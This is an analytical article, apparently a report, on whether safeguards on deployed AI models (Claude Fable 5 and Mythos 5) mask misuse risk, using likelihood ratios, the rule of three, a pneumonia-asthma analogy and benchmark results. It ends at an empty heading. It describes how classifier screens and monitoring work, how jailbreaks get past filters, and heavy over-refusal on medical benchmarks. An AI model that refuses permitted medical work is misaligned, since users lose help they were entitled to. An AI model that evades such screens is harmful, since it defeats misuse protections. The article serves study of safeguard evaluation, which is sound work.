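# Whether Safeguards on Deployed AI Models Hide Their Risk of Misuse

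## The model and the deployed system

A large language model is a computer program that learns from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Skills that help a biologist or a network administrator can also help someone who wants to grow a pathogen or break into a hospital's records. Companies that develop the most capable models therefore rarely offer them without safeguards, which are measures meant to stop people from using a model for harm. They train the models to refuse dangerous requests, use other AI systems to screen users' exchanges with the model, watch for suspicious accounts, and limit some versions to vetted customers.

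Strictly speaking, the model is the trained network, a huge set of numbers called weights that are fixed by training. The deployed system is the model as users encounter it, with its refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules. The two can behave very differently, and most of what outsiders know about misuse comes from deployed systems.

### One model in two forms

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. It released Fable 5 to the general public with filters that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. When a filter flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic released Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity filters lifted to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defenders of important software.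 Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco and Nvidia, had access to Mythos through the programme that month.

If a member of the public asks Fable 5 for an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of it, either Opus 4.8 handles the request or it goes unanswered. An engineer at a Glasswing firm can make the same request and get the model's full strength. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long technical document that came with the release, reports that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 is the strongest model the company had evaluated on them. Testing the model's hacking skill through Fable 5 would therefore in effect measure Opus 4.8. The difference disappears on other subjects. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no handover, and in those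 sessions Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform about equally.

Mythos 5 still has some safeguards, so it is not quite the bare model. Glasswing partners got it with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. For biologists, Anthropic planned the reverse, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on. Mythos 5 also keeps its refusal training. Without any of the outer filters, it still gave a harmless response to about 97% of the harmful requests in Anthropic's standard test, much the same as Fable 5.

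The name "Mythos 5.1" also refers to two versions of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards when the company tests it, but vetted customers receive a version with only certain safeguards relaxed. Test results for the version without safeguards may not hold for the one customers receive.

The arrangement was still in place in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described one underlying model in two forms. Restricted release is not unique to Anthropic. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI had also faced a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

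### The layers, from the inside out

A model first learns from general text. The developer then trains it to act as an assistant, which includes teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal is the model's own trained decision not to carry out a request. Because refusal training changes the weights, any copy of the weights includes it, so it is hard to separate neatly from the model. The model usually remains able to do what it has been trained to refuse. Developers therefore keep a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse, to find out what the network can do. Users can sometimes get past refusals with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats a safeguard.

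Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen requests or answers and block those they flag. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's cybersecurity screen works in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity while it works, checks all traffic. Suspicious traffic goes to a second language model, which uses the conversation and the probe's result to decide whether to block. The developer can choose how sensitive to make the system. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this over-blocking a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

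A blocked request can end in a refusal or in fallback, where a weaker model answers in place of the stronger one. Anthropic's own apps fell back automatically and notified the user. Software developers who used Fable 5 through its API got a block with a reason by default, but could turn fallback on. The same flagged request might therefore produce an error message in one place and a usable answer in another. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, produced some working exploits in Anthropic's tests, though far fewer than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the model's limits when it says Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A user who falls back to Opus 4.8 loses the newer model's extra ability but still has a capable model with its own safeguards.

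Monitoring lets the developer search stored traffic after the fact for patterns that are not visible in any single request, and then close accounts or retrain the classifiers. Anthropic required all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic from business customers, to be stored for 30 days for this purpose. One reason it gave was that some attacks are spread across many requests.

How much a developer can see depends on such terms, and they change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a system in which business customers keep the data on their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use the model with no data retention. Developers' public reports of misuse also come from monitoring, so a change in what developers can see affects what the public can read about misuse.

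The outermost layer is control over who can use the model. Anthropic used this control in April 2026, when it gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to Glasswing partners and made wider release conditional on better safeguards. Trusted access programmes give vetted users a version with some safeguards lifted, and by September Anthropic had one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

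Access alone can greatly affect a model's record of misuse. On June 12, three days after launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both new models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for all users, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. The public could not misuse Fable 5 during those nearly three weeks, even though its weights had not changed.

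The other layers change with less notice. At launch, the biology classifier flagged almost everything related to biology. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, although requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. In September, Fable 5.1 let everyone search for software flaws but still restricted writing exploits. Misuse counts for Fable 5 in June and late August would therefore describe two different deployed systems built on the same model.

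### Hiding an ability and keeping it from forming

The safeguards described so far leave the ability in the model's weights. The Fable and Mythos pair shows this clearly, since lifting the cybersecurity filters immediately makes the skill available again.

A developer can also act earlier, by removing texts from the training data that would teach the model, for example, how to make a virus spread more easily. Where this works, the model never learns the ability, so neither a jailbreak nor a copy of the weights will provide it. Someone would have to add it through further training or by supplying the missing documents. The system card for Fable 5 mentions in general terms that Anthropic filtered the training data, but does not present this as a protection against misuse.

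How far prevention can go is less clear, because some dangerous abilities come from useful ones. A model that can repair code will also tend to notice where the code fails. Anthropic reports that its newest models were better than AI models built specifically for proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although it had not explicitly trained them for the task. The virus is used to carry gene therapies, but the company pointed out that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

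The two kinds of measure can look alike to an ordinary user, since both lead to an unhelpful answer. They differ once the safeguards fail or somebody removes them. This difference matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because anyone who has the parameters can remove the safeguards. It also matters for closed models. Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing its parameters.

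### Terms for ability, help and harm

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model can do when nothing holds it back and someone prompts it well | With its filters off, Mythos 5 turns a known browser flaw into a working exploit |
| Uplift | How much more a person achieves with the model than with the other means available | A student needs four weeks to plan an experiment with a search engine, and one week with the model |
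| Misuse | Use of a model to cause or prepare harm, whether or not harm follows | A criminal gets a model to write ransomware and never sends it |
| Observed harm | Harm that happened, that someone noticed, and that someone traced to an AI model | Police seize an extortionist's laptop and find the chat in which a model wrote the code |
| Underlying risk, or inherent risk | The expected harm if the model were available without safeguards | What a year of Fable 5 would bring with no refusals, classifiers or monitoring |
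| Residual risk | The expected harm that remains with the safeguards in place | What the same year brings with Fable 5 as Anthropic actually offers it |

A very capable model gives no uplift on a task that a free tool already does as well, and the baseline for comparison changes whenever a rival releases something better. The word "uplift" also has different senses, even within one company. In its launch post, Anthropic tied uplift to help that malicious users "couldn't have received from other sources". In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) used the word to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without, judged by speed, scale and depth. A gang that uses a model to do the same work faster than its old software did would show uplift in the second sense but hardly any in the first.

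Expected harm is the sum of the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, so a remote chance of a very large disaster can make up most of it. The difference between underlying and residual risk is the harm that the safeguards prevent. Nobody can observe this difference directly, because it depends on a release without the safeguards that never took place. Developers offer a judgement instead. For help with novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic concluded that its new classifiers and vetting significantly reduce the risk compared with releasing Fable 5 without them, but it did not quantify the reduction.

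### The question

When a deployed system shows little misuse, the model inside it may be of no real help to an attacker, but there are other possible explanations. The safeguards may have stopped the people who tried. Few people may have tried, because they lacked interest, expected a refusal or a ban (deterrence), or used another model or tool instead (displacement). Or harm may have happened that nobody saw or connected with AI. Several of these explanations can be true together. For Fable 5, Anthropic's published results for its counterpart, Mythos 5, already rule out the explanation that the model is of no real help with hacking. Most public models have no such counterpart with published results.

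The opposite mistake is to credit the safeguards with preventing every harm that did not occur. Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that Anthropic itself considers probably innocent, so the number of blocked requests does not measure how many attacks were prevented. Blocking a malicious request may not prevent harm either, because the person might have found the same information with a search engine or never have carried out the plan.

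Researchers and developers use several kinds of evidence, and safeguards distort each differently. The results of capability tests depend on which configuration the tester ran. Trials that compare people working with and without a model can understate how much it helps if it refuses some of them. Developers' reports of misuse cover only what their monitoring catches on their own platforms, among people whom other safeguards did not deter. Open-weight models and trusted access programmes show how people use models under weaker safeguards, but the models or the users also differ. Red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, measures how hard they are to break but not how many malicious people would make the effort. Police files, incident databases and security firms' records cover more than one platform but seldom establish which model, if any, the attacker used.

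## What can be inferred when no harm is observed

The absence of observed harm is evidence that a model has little dangerous capability only to the extent that we would have seen harm if the capability were high. That condition may hold fairly well for a model that is openly available without safeguards, but it can fail almost completely for a deployed system with safeguards. Simple arithmetic shows how large the failure is.

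### Likelihoods and the fishing net

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio. Here it is the probability of seeing no harm if the model's capability is low, divided by the probability of seeing no harm if its capability is high. Multiplying the prior odds of low versus high capability by this ratio gives the updated odds. For example, a ratio of 10 changes even odds to ten to one, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

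The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), used such ratios to examine the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taken literally, the slogan is too strong. If finding something would favour one hypothesis, failing to find it must favour the rival at least slightly, because the probabilities of finding it and not finding it add up to one under each hypothesis. But one result can be much stronger evidence than the other. Sober's main example is fossils. Suppose there is a 1% chance of finding a fossil midway between two species if they share an ancestor, and a 0.01% chance if they do not. Finding one would favour shared ancestry by 100 to 1, while finding none would favour separate ancestry by only about 1.01 to 1.

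Sober also discusses a story that the physicist Arthur Eddington told in 1939. In the version quoted in Today in Science History's *Ichthyologist Quotes*, a man who studies fish casts a net into the sea, examines his catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. Suppose he catches twenty fish with a net whose holes are two inches wide, so that anything smaller escapes. With a fine net, all twenty fish would certainly be long if the sea held no small ones, but the probability would be about one in a million if half the fish were small. With the coarse net, all twenty are certain to be long in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and further casts will not raise it.

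If a safeguard stopped every dangerous request, no harm would be observed whether or not the model could be misused without it. Real safeguards let some dangerous requests through, so the absence of observed harm is still some evidence that the model's underlying risk is low.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer (2024) points out that scientists who study the deep past often argue from missing evidence even when they were unlikely to find any. Brewer argues that this reasoning is still warranted because it gives researchers a framework for investigating the auxiliary assumptions it depends on. This is useful for planning research on misuse, where a lack of observed harm should prompt researchers to find out how many attackers tried. But it does not provide a degree of confidence, which anyone deciding whether to lift a safeguard needs.

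### A formula for observed harm

A simple model separates the quantities involved:

**Expected observed harms = N(1 − r)cd**

- N is the number of attempts at misuse in some period.
- r is the share of attempts that the safeguards block.
- c is the chance that an attempt leads to harm once the model's help gets through.
- d is the chance that somebody notices the harm and traces it to the model.

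A count of observed harms constrains only the product of these terms.

An attempt here means a person's whole effort, which may involve many requests. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) count a novice as attempting misuse only if they spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The distinction between attempts and requests affects r. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, and a person sends 100 versions of a request that each have an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one gets through is about 63%. One answer may be far too little for the plan, but a filter that blocks 99% of requests can still stop a much smaller share of attempts.

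Suppose that 1,000 people each try once in a year to misuse a model, that safeguards block 99% of the attempts, and that half of all harms are observed. Ten attempts get through. If c, the chance that an unblocked attempt causes harm, is 5%, the expected number of observed harms is 10 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.25. If c is 0.1%, the expected number is 0.005. When attempts are independent and each has a small chance of ending in an observed harm, the probability of observing none is close to e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of observed harms.

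| Share of attempts blocked | Expected observed harms, c = 5% | Probability of none | Expected observed harms, c = 0.1% | Probability of none | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.005 | 0.995 | About 1.3 |
| 0% | 25 | About 10⁻¹¹ | 0.5 | 0.61 | Tens of billions |

With the safeguards on, a fiftyfold difference in how dangerous the model's help is barely changes the chance of a year with no observed harm. Someone who began at even odds between the two values of c should end that year about 56% confident in the lower one. Without safeguards, the same observation would nearly rule out the higher value.

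Ten attempts on an unprotected model lead to the same expected count as 1,000 attempts on a model whose safeguards block 99% of them. With that block rate, it would take 100,000 attempts to provide as much evidence as 1,000 attempts without safeguards. The result is also sensitive to r. If the safeguards block 90% of attempts instead of 99%, the likelihood ratio rises from 1.3 to about 12. Anyone who infers low capability from the absence of observed harm is therefore relying on an estimate of r, whether or not they state it.

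Even a good estimate of c would not show how capable the model is, because c also depends on the user's skill, the materials available and the target's defences. It can be tiny even when the model is very capable.

### Upper limits from a count of zero

The example above compares two chosen values of c, but doctors often need to know how large a risk could be when nothing has gone wrong yet. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of an answer that the statistician Hanley had published in 1983. If each of n patients independently runs a risk p of a complication, the probability that none of them suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Hanley called this the rule of three. Eypasch applied it to published series of keyhole operations in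 which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

With 1,000 attempts at misuse and no observed harm, the rule puts the chance that an attempt ends in an observed harm at no more than 0.003. Dividing this by the share of attempts that get through and by the chance of detection gives a limit on c. With no blocking, the limit is 0.003 / 0.5, or 0.006. With 99% blocked, it is 0.003 / (0.01 × 0.5), or 0.6. So even after a year with no observed harm under strong safeguards, the model's help could still lead to harm in more than half of the attempts that get through.

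A rate of 0.006 harms per attempt can still be too high if the harm is severe. At that rate, 1,000 attempts a year on an unprotected model would cause six harms. That might be tolerable if the harms were defaced websites, but even one engineered epidemic would be too many.

No one should treat the upper limit of 0.6 as a cautious estimate of c either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations or decisions. It recommends putting all the available information into the prior, the range of beliefs held before the data came in, and carrying the full uncertainty forward. Few people would believe that 60% of the novices who get past a filter go on to cause a disaster, but they doubt it for reasons other than the quiet year. The quiet year adds little to those reasons, because on its own it gives an upper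 limit as high as 0.6.

All of this assumes that d is known. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, advises them to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for adverse events, how many patients they studied, and for how long whenever a trial reports zero events. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report that they have had none, burglary is at least rare there, but the same report from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence.

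Drug safety is a closer match to AI misuse, because much of the evidence on medicines already on sale comes from people who choose to report a problem. Regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to classify how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Developers' reports of misuse have a similar weakness, and it is often worse because no developer knows how many of its users are trying to do harm, whereas a drug company knows roughly how many doses it has sold.

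### When attempts are not alike

The calculations assume that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is more plausible for surgical patients than for jailbreaks. Once somebody finds a way past a filter and posts it online, everyone can use it. Suppose that each year there is a 99% chance that the safeguards hold against everybody and a 1% chance that a public jailbreak lets all 1,000 people through. The average share blocked is still 99%. With c at 5%, the expected number of observed harms is still 0.25, but it now comes almost entirely from a 1% chance of a year with about 25 of them. The probability of a clean year therefore rises from 0.78 to 0.99, and the likelihood ratio falls from 1.3 to about 1.01. The rule of three no longer gives any limit on c, since even a model whose help always led to harm would have a clean record in 99 years out of 100.

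Averages also mislead if skilled attackers get through more often. Suppose the safeguards stop all of 990 novices but none of ten experts, so the share blocked is again 99%. Suppose also that the model's help would lead to harm for 1% of novices and 50% of experts. The average c across all 1,000 people is then about 1.5%, and the formula gives 0.07 expected observed harms. The correct figure is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5, which is more than thirty times as high.

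In that situation, a year with no observed harm would be decent evidence that the experts' chance of success is lower than 50%. It would be no evidence about the novices, because none of them received the help. This is a problem because much of the worry about advanced models concerns the help they might give people without expertise. Experts may also be better at avoiding detection. If only one in twenty of their harms were detected, the expected number of observed harms would drop from 2.5 back to 0.25.

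### Other explanations for a quiet record

Each possible explanation for a quiet record acts on one term of the formula and calls for its own kind of check.

| Explanation | Effect in the formula | Evidence that would help to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | Low c | Tests of the model without safeguards |
| Blocking | r close to 1 | Attempts by testers to get past the safeguards |
| Deterrence | Low N | Changes in the number of attempts when safeguards change |
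| Displacement | Low N for this model, higher N for others | Records from other models and tools |
| Few attempts | Low N, with or without safeguards | How often people tried such things before AI |
| Practical obstacles after the advice | Low c, even if capability is high | Trials and case histories that follow a plan to its end |
| Harm not detected | Low d | Investigations that look for signs of AI use |
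| Too little time | Low d for now | How long earlier plots took |

Deterrence, displacement and lack of interest all lower N, but they lead to different forecasts of what would happen without the safeguards. People whom the safeguards had put off would come back, while people who never wanted to cause harm would still not try. If safeguards deter half of those who would otherwise try, the 1,000 attempts in the example would become 2,000 without them. At a c of 5%, the underlying risk is then 100 harms a year, compared with a residual risk of 0.5 harms a year. With displacement, some of those 100 harms are already happening through other models, so the safeguards' net benefit to society is smaller than one would estimate from the developer's own figures.

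For biological attacks, the lack of observed harm may be mostly due to how few people attempt them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that people with the skills to use such a weapon do not necessarily want to. With so few people trying, even an unprotected model might go years without an observed harm. If there are five serious attempts a year, each has a 5% chance of success, and every success is detected, the expected number of observed harms is 0.25, the same as in the first worked example.

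The small numbers also make it hard to say what stops the people who do try. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, too few to show whether lack of knowledge is the main barrier. Cybersecurity researchers, by contrast, have a huge sample of successful and failed attacks to learn from.

Practical obstacles can defeat an attacker who has the right information. According to Transformer, the Aum Shinrikyo cult made enough of the nerve agent sarin in 1995 to kill hundreds of people or more if its members had turned the liquid into an aerosol, as they first planned. Instead, they pierced plastic bags of it with umbrella tips on the Tokyo subway, and 14 people died. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that a model can give sophisticated laboratory guidance but cannot yet replace the biological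 materials and physical experiments that an attack needs.

The victim's defences may also prevent harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collected expert estimates for successive stages of an attack. For the stage where intruders who already control a network do their damage, the experts put the baseline chance of success at 80%, which leaves AI little room to improve on it. They thought that intruders who fail at this stage do so mainly because of the target's own defences, such as offline backups, which more technical skill does not overcome.

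A low c for reasons like these is good news, but it depends more on the model's surroundings than on the model. If cheap laboratory services removed the obstacles, the model would become more dangerous without any change to its weights.

Harm may not have been observed because too little time has passed since a model's release. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so if a plot takes twelve months from first question to attack, the attack could not have appeared in anyone's records by that December, however much the model had helped.

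### The patients with asthma

A case from medicine shows how a protective measure can make a high risk look low. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients, they scored 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, while logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

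Another method in the trial produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but the rule reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

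The rule correctly described patients under existing care, but using it to decide admissions could have killed people. A hospital that followed it would have sent asthma patients home, depriving them of the intensive care that had made them look safe. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

The researchers could have fixed this fault in the neural networks, for instance by leaving asthma out of the data, but they still decided not to use the networks on patients. The readable rules had revealed the asthma problem, but nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The project used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same asthma pattern, but which the researchers could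 correct by changing a single number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 had died. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that researchers on the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients had received earlier and more aggressive care.

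Refusals and filters reduce the harm from a deployed AI model, much as intensive care reduces deaths among high-risk patients. A developer who reports that a deployed system has caused little harm may be accurately describing the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, but it is a mistake to use that report to argue for removing them. *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (2022) proposes that hospitals show, alongside each risk score, the treatment that the patient is assumed to get. Anyone who claims that a model is low-risk could likewise list the safeguards that the claim depends on.

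Developers have an advantage over hospitals here because they can safely run a model without its safeguards in a closed test. It would usually be unethical for a hospital to withhold or randomise care just to get cleaner data.

People make the same mistake about disasters. When precautions work, the damage is small, and the public concludes that the precautions were unnecessary. This is called the preparedness paradox, a term that goes back at least to 1949 and came into wide use again during the COVID-19 pandemic. It matters for AI whenever governments or companies have to decide whether a restriction has served its purpose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that a condition for relaxing such an agreement should reflect the true level of risk, even when companies with money at stake are trying to meet it. A period without observed harm under the restrictions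 would be a poor condition by that standard, because the restrictions may be the reason no harm was observed.

### Giving safeguards credit they have not earned

The preparedness paradox is easy to misuse. Anyone can defend a useless precaution by saying that things would have been terrible without it, and no one can refute that claim by pointing out that no harm was observed.

The formula shows when the defence is reasonable. If c is 5%, the probability of a clean year is 0.78 with 99% of attempts blocked and about 10⁻¹¹ with none blocked, so a clean year is overwhelming evidence that something is stopping the attackers. If c is 0.1%, the two probabilities are 0.995 and 0.61. They differ by a factor of only about 1.6, and the year would probably have been clean even with no attempts blocked. A clean year therefore supports the safeguard only if separate evidence shows that the model is dangerous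 and that people are trying to misuse it.

Counting blocked attempts does not solve this problem. In the worked example, the safeguards block 990 attempts whatever the value of c. If c is 5%, they prevent about 50 harms, and if it is 0.1%, about one. In the asthma case, too, giving intensive care all the credit for the patients' survival would overstate its effect. In a later account in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana adds that patients with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

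Companies now base important safety claims on their safeguards, but the evidence they have published that these safeguards work is uneven. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* compared four developers on an earlier generation of models. It judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent but incomplete evidence that their safeguards against misuse were robust. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about how its safeguards worked, and xAI had announced filters for chemical and biological weapons without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

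To test a claim that safeguards prevented harm, a developer has to estimate each term of the formula separately, using methods that could count against the claim. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two of these measurements, in which testers try to misuse the model first without safeguards and then with them. If the first test finds no dangerous ability, the absence of harm can't be credited to the safeguards. The paper adds that the tests are not conclusive when testers fail to cause harm, since a real attacker may put in much more effort.

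Clymer and colleagues propose a way to turn such results into an estimate of harm prevented. Their method starts with two curves for novices. The first gives the chance of success after a given amount of time, and the second shows how much time people are willing to spend. Together they give the risk without the AI system. The developer then estimates how much time a helpful-only version would save, which gives the risk before safeguards. Next, paid testers try to get the protected system to answer forbidden requests, and the developer adds the hours they need to the time required in the first curve. If getting past the safeguards takes an attacker longer than the model's help would save, most attackers gain nothing by trying. The difference in estimated risk between the unprotected and protected versions is the reduction attributed to the safeguards.

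Each step can produce a result unfavorable to the developer, for example if the testers break through the safeguards in an afternoon. The weakest input is how much time attackers are willing to spend, because some of the model's inputs come from expert surveys and there are few real attackers to check them against.

Changes to a deployed system can also serve as a test, provided the developer states its forecast beforehand. Suppose a company loosens a filter so that it blocks 90% of attempts instead of 99%. If c is 5%, the expected number of observed harms rises from 0.25 a year to 2.5, and the chance of another year with no observed harm falls to about 8%. Such a year would be evidence against the company's earlier claim that the strict filter had been preventing dozens of harms. The test works only if attackers are still trying and someone is still monitoring for harm. It is also appropriate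 only for harms that society can tolerate a few times. For a biological weapon, the estimate has to come from a closed test of what the model can do with its safeguards off.

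## Capability tests with safeguards on and off

A capability test measures how many of a set of tasks a model completes. On a deployed system, the result also depends on how often safeguards interrupt the model and how the tester scores the interrupted tasks. On one well-known science test, changing only how interrupted tasks were scored moved Fable 5 from second place to ninety-fourth.

### Independent tests of Fable 5

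Several testing organisations found in June 2026 that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected their results. Vals AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with fallback on, so that Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5's filters blocked. The score was 93.18%, but it fell to 55.56% when Vals AI instead counted every refusal as a failure.

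These two figures give a rough count of the refusals. A score of 55.56% is 110 correct answers, and 93.18% is about 185. The difference is about 75 questions that the filters blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. That leaves at most about 123 questions for Fable 5 itself. It answered at least 89% of those correctly, so the 55.56% score is low mostly because of the filters.

The filters had little effect on other subjects. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, although the model refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. In the Intelligence Index run by Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, about 8% of tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions.

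On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks it handled alone and 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the safeguards. Some switches happened partway through a task and appeared only in a separate log. A tester who did not search that log would have credited Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

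*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of eight medical and biological tests run in July 2026. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which resemble those in the American medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of the cases in RareBench, which asks for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused almost nothing on these two tests. The refused questions were not especially difficult. All three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 missed or refused.

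Okonkwo and colleagues used the API, where fallback is off by default. As one would expect with that setting, none of the 1,945 refusals in their study led to an answer from Opus 4.8, though they thought this was inconsistent with Anthropic's description of fallback.

### Scoring a blocked question

A tester can treat a blocked question in four ways, and each produces a score with a different meaning.

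| What the tester does | What the score measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the question wrong | What a user gets with fallback off | Fable 5 scores 55.56% on GPQA Diamond |
| Lets the weaker model answer | What a user gets with fallback on | Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 together score 93.18% on GPQA Diamond |
| Leaves the question out | How well the model does on questions the filters let through | Fable 5 scores 96.6% on the MedQA questions it answered |
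| Removes the filters before the test | Something close to what the model can do | Mythos 5 scores 94.1% on GPQA Diamond |

The blended score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond is close to the score of Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, because the test is too easy to separate the best models. Opus 4.8 can therefore fill in for the stronger model on this test without much loss. Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated and plans to stop reporting it.

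On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder test made up of command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Fable 5 fell back in 20.9% of its trials. If the two models did equally well in all other trials, fallback lowered the success rate in the affected trials by about 18 percentage points (3.7 divided by 0.209). On SWE-bench Pro, which consists of ordinary software repairs, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. Anthropic published no Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity filters block the central task.

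Leaving blocked questions out of the score can bias it, because filters do not block questions at random. *JudgeSense* (2026), which studied language models that grade other models' work, ran into the same problem when one grader declined a quarter of the items in a task and another declined none. Its remedy is to publish worst-case bounds next to the score on answered items. The lower bound is the score if every refused question is counted as wrong, and the upper bound is the score if they are all counted as right.

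For Fable 5 on MedQA, the bounds are 79.7% and about 97%, and the other models' success on the refused questions suggests that its true score is near the upper bound. On RareBench, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases and put the right diagnosis first in four, so the bounds run from 0.4% to 99.7%, which is too wide a range to show the model's diagnostic skill. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the prompt and tried the refused cases again, Fable 5 answered 104 of them and put the right diagnosis first in 39.4% of those. The other models did so in 21% to 28% of the full set. However, the 104 cases may be unusual, since they are only the ones that the filters let through.

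The same caution applies to the study's main result, that Fable 5 matched or beat the other models on every test once refusals were excluded. That result compares Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on all questions. A fair comparison would score every model on the same questions.

The problem is worse in tests for dangerous abilities, because the filters target the very subjects being tested. If testers marked blocked questions wrong, a capable model would look ignorant of biological weapons, and if they left those questions out, mostly harmless ones would remain. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that a score without the filters describes a version the public cannot use. Customers therefore have good reason to ignore such a score, but anyone estimating the model's underlying risk needs it.

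Testers also cannot rank models by safety using the refusal rate alone. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built on biological research prompts, includes a control set of explicitly harmful prompts that every model ought to refuse. Seven of the models refused only 9% to 73% of them. If one of these models rarely refuses legitimate research questions, that may be because it refuses few prompts of any kind.

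### Getting behind refusals

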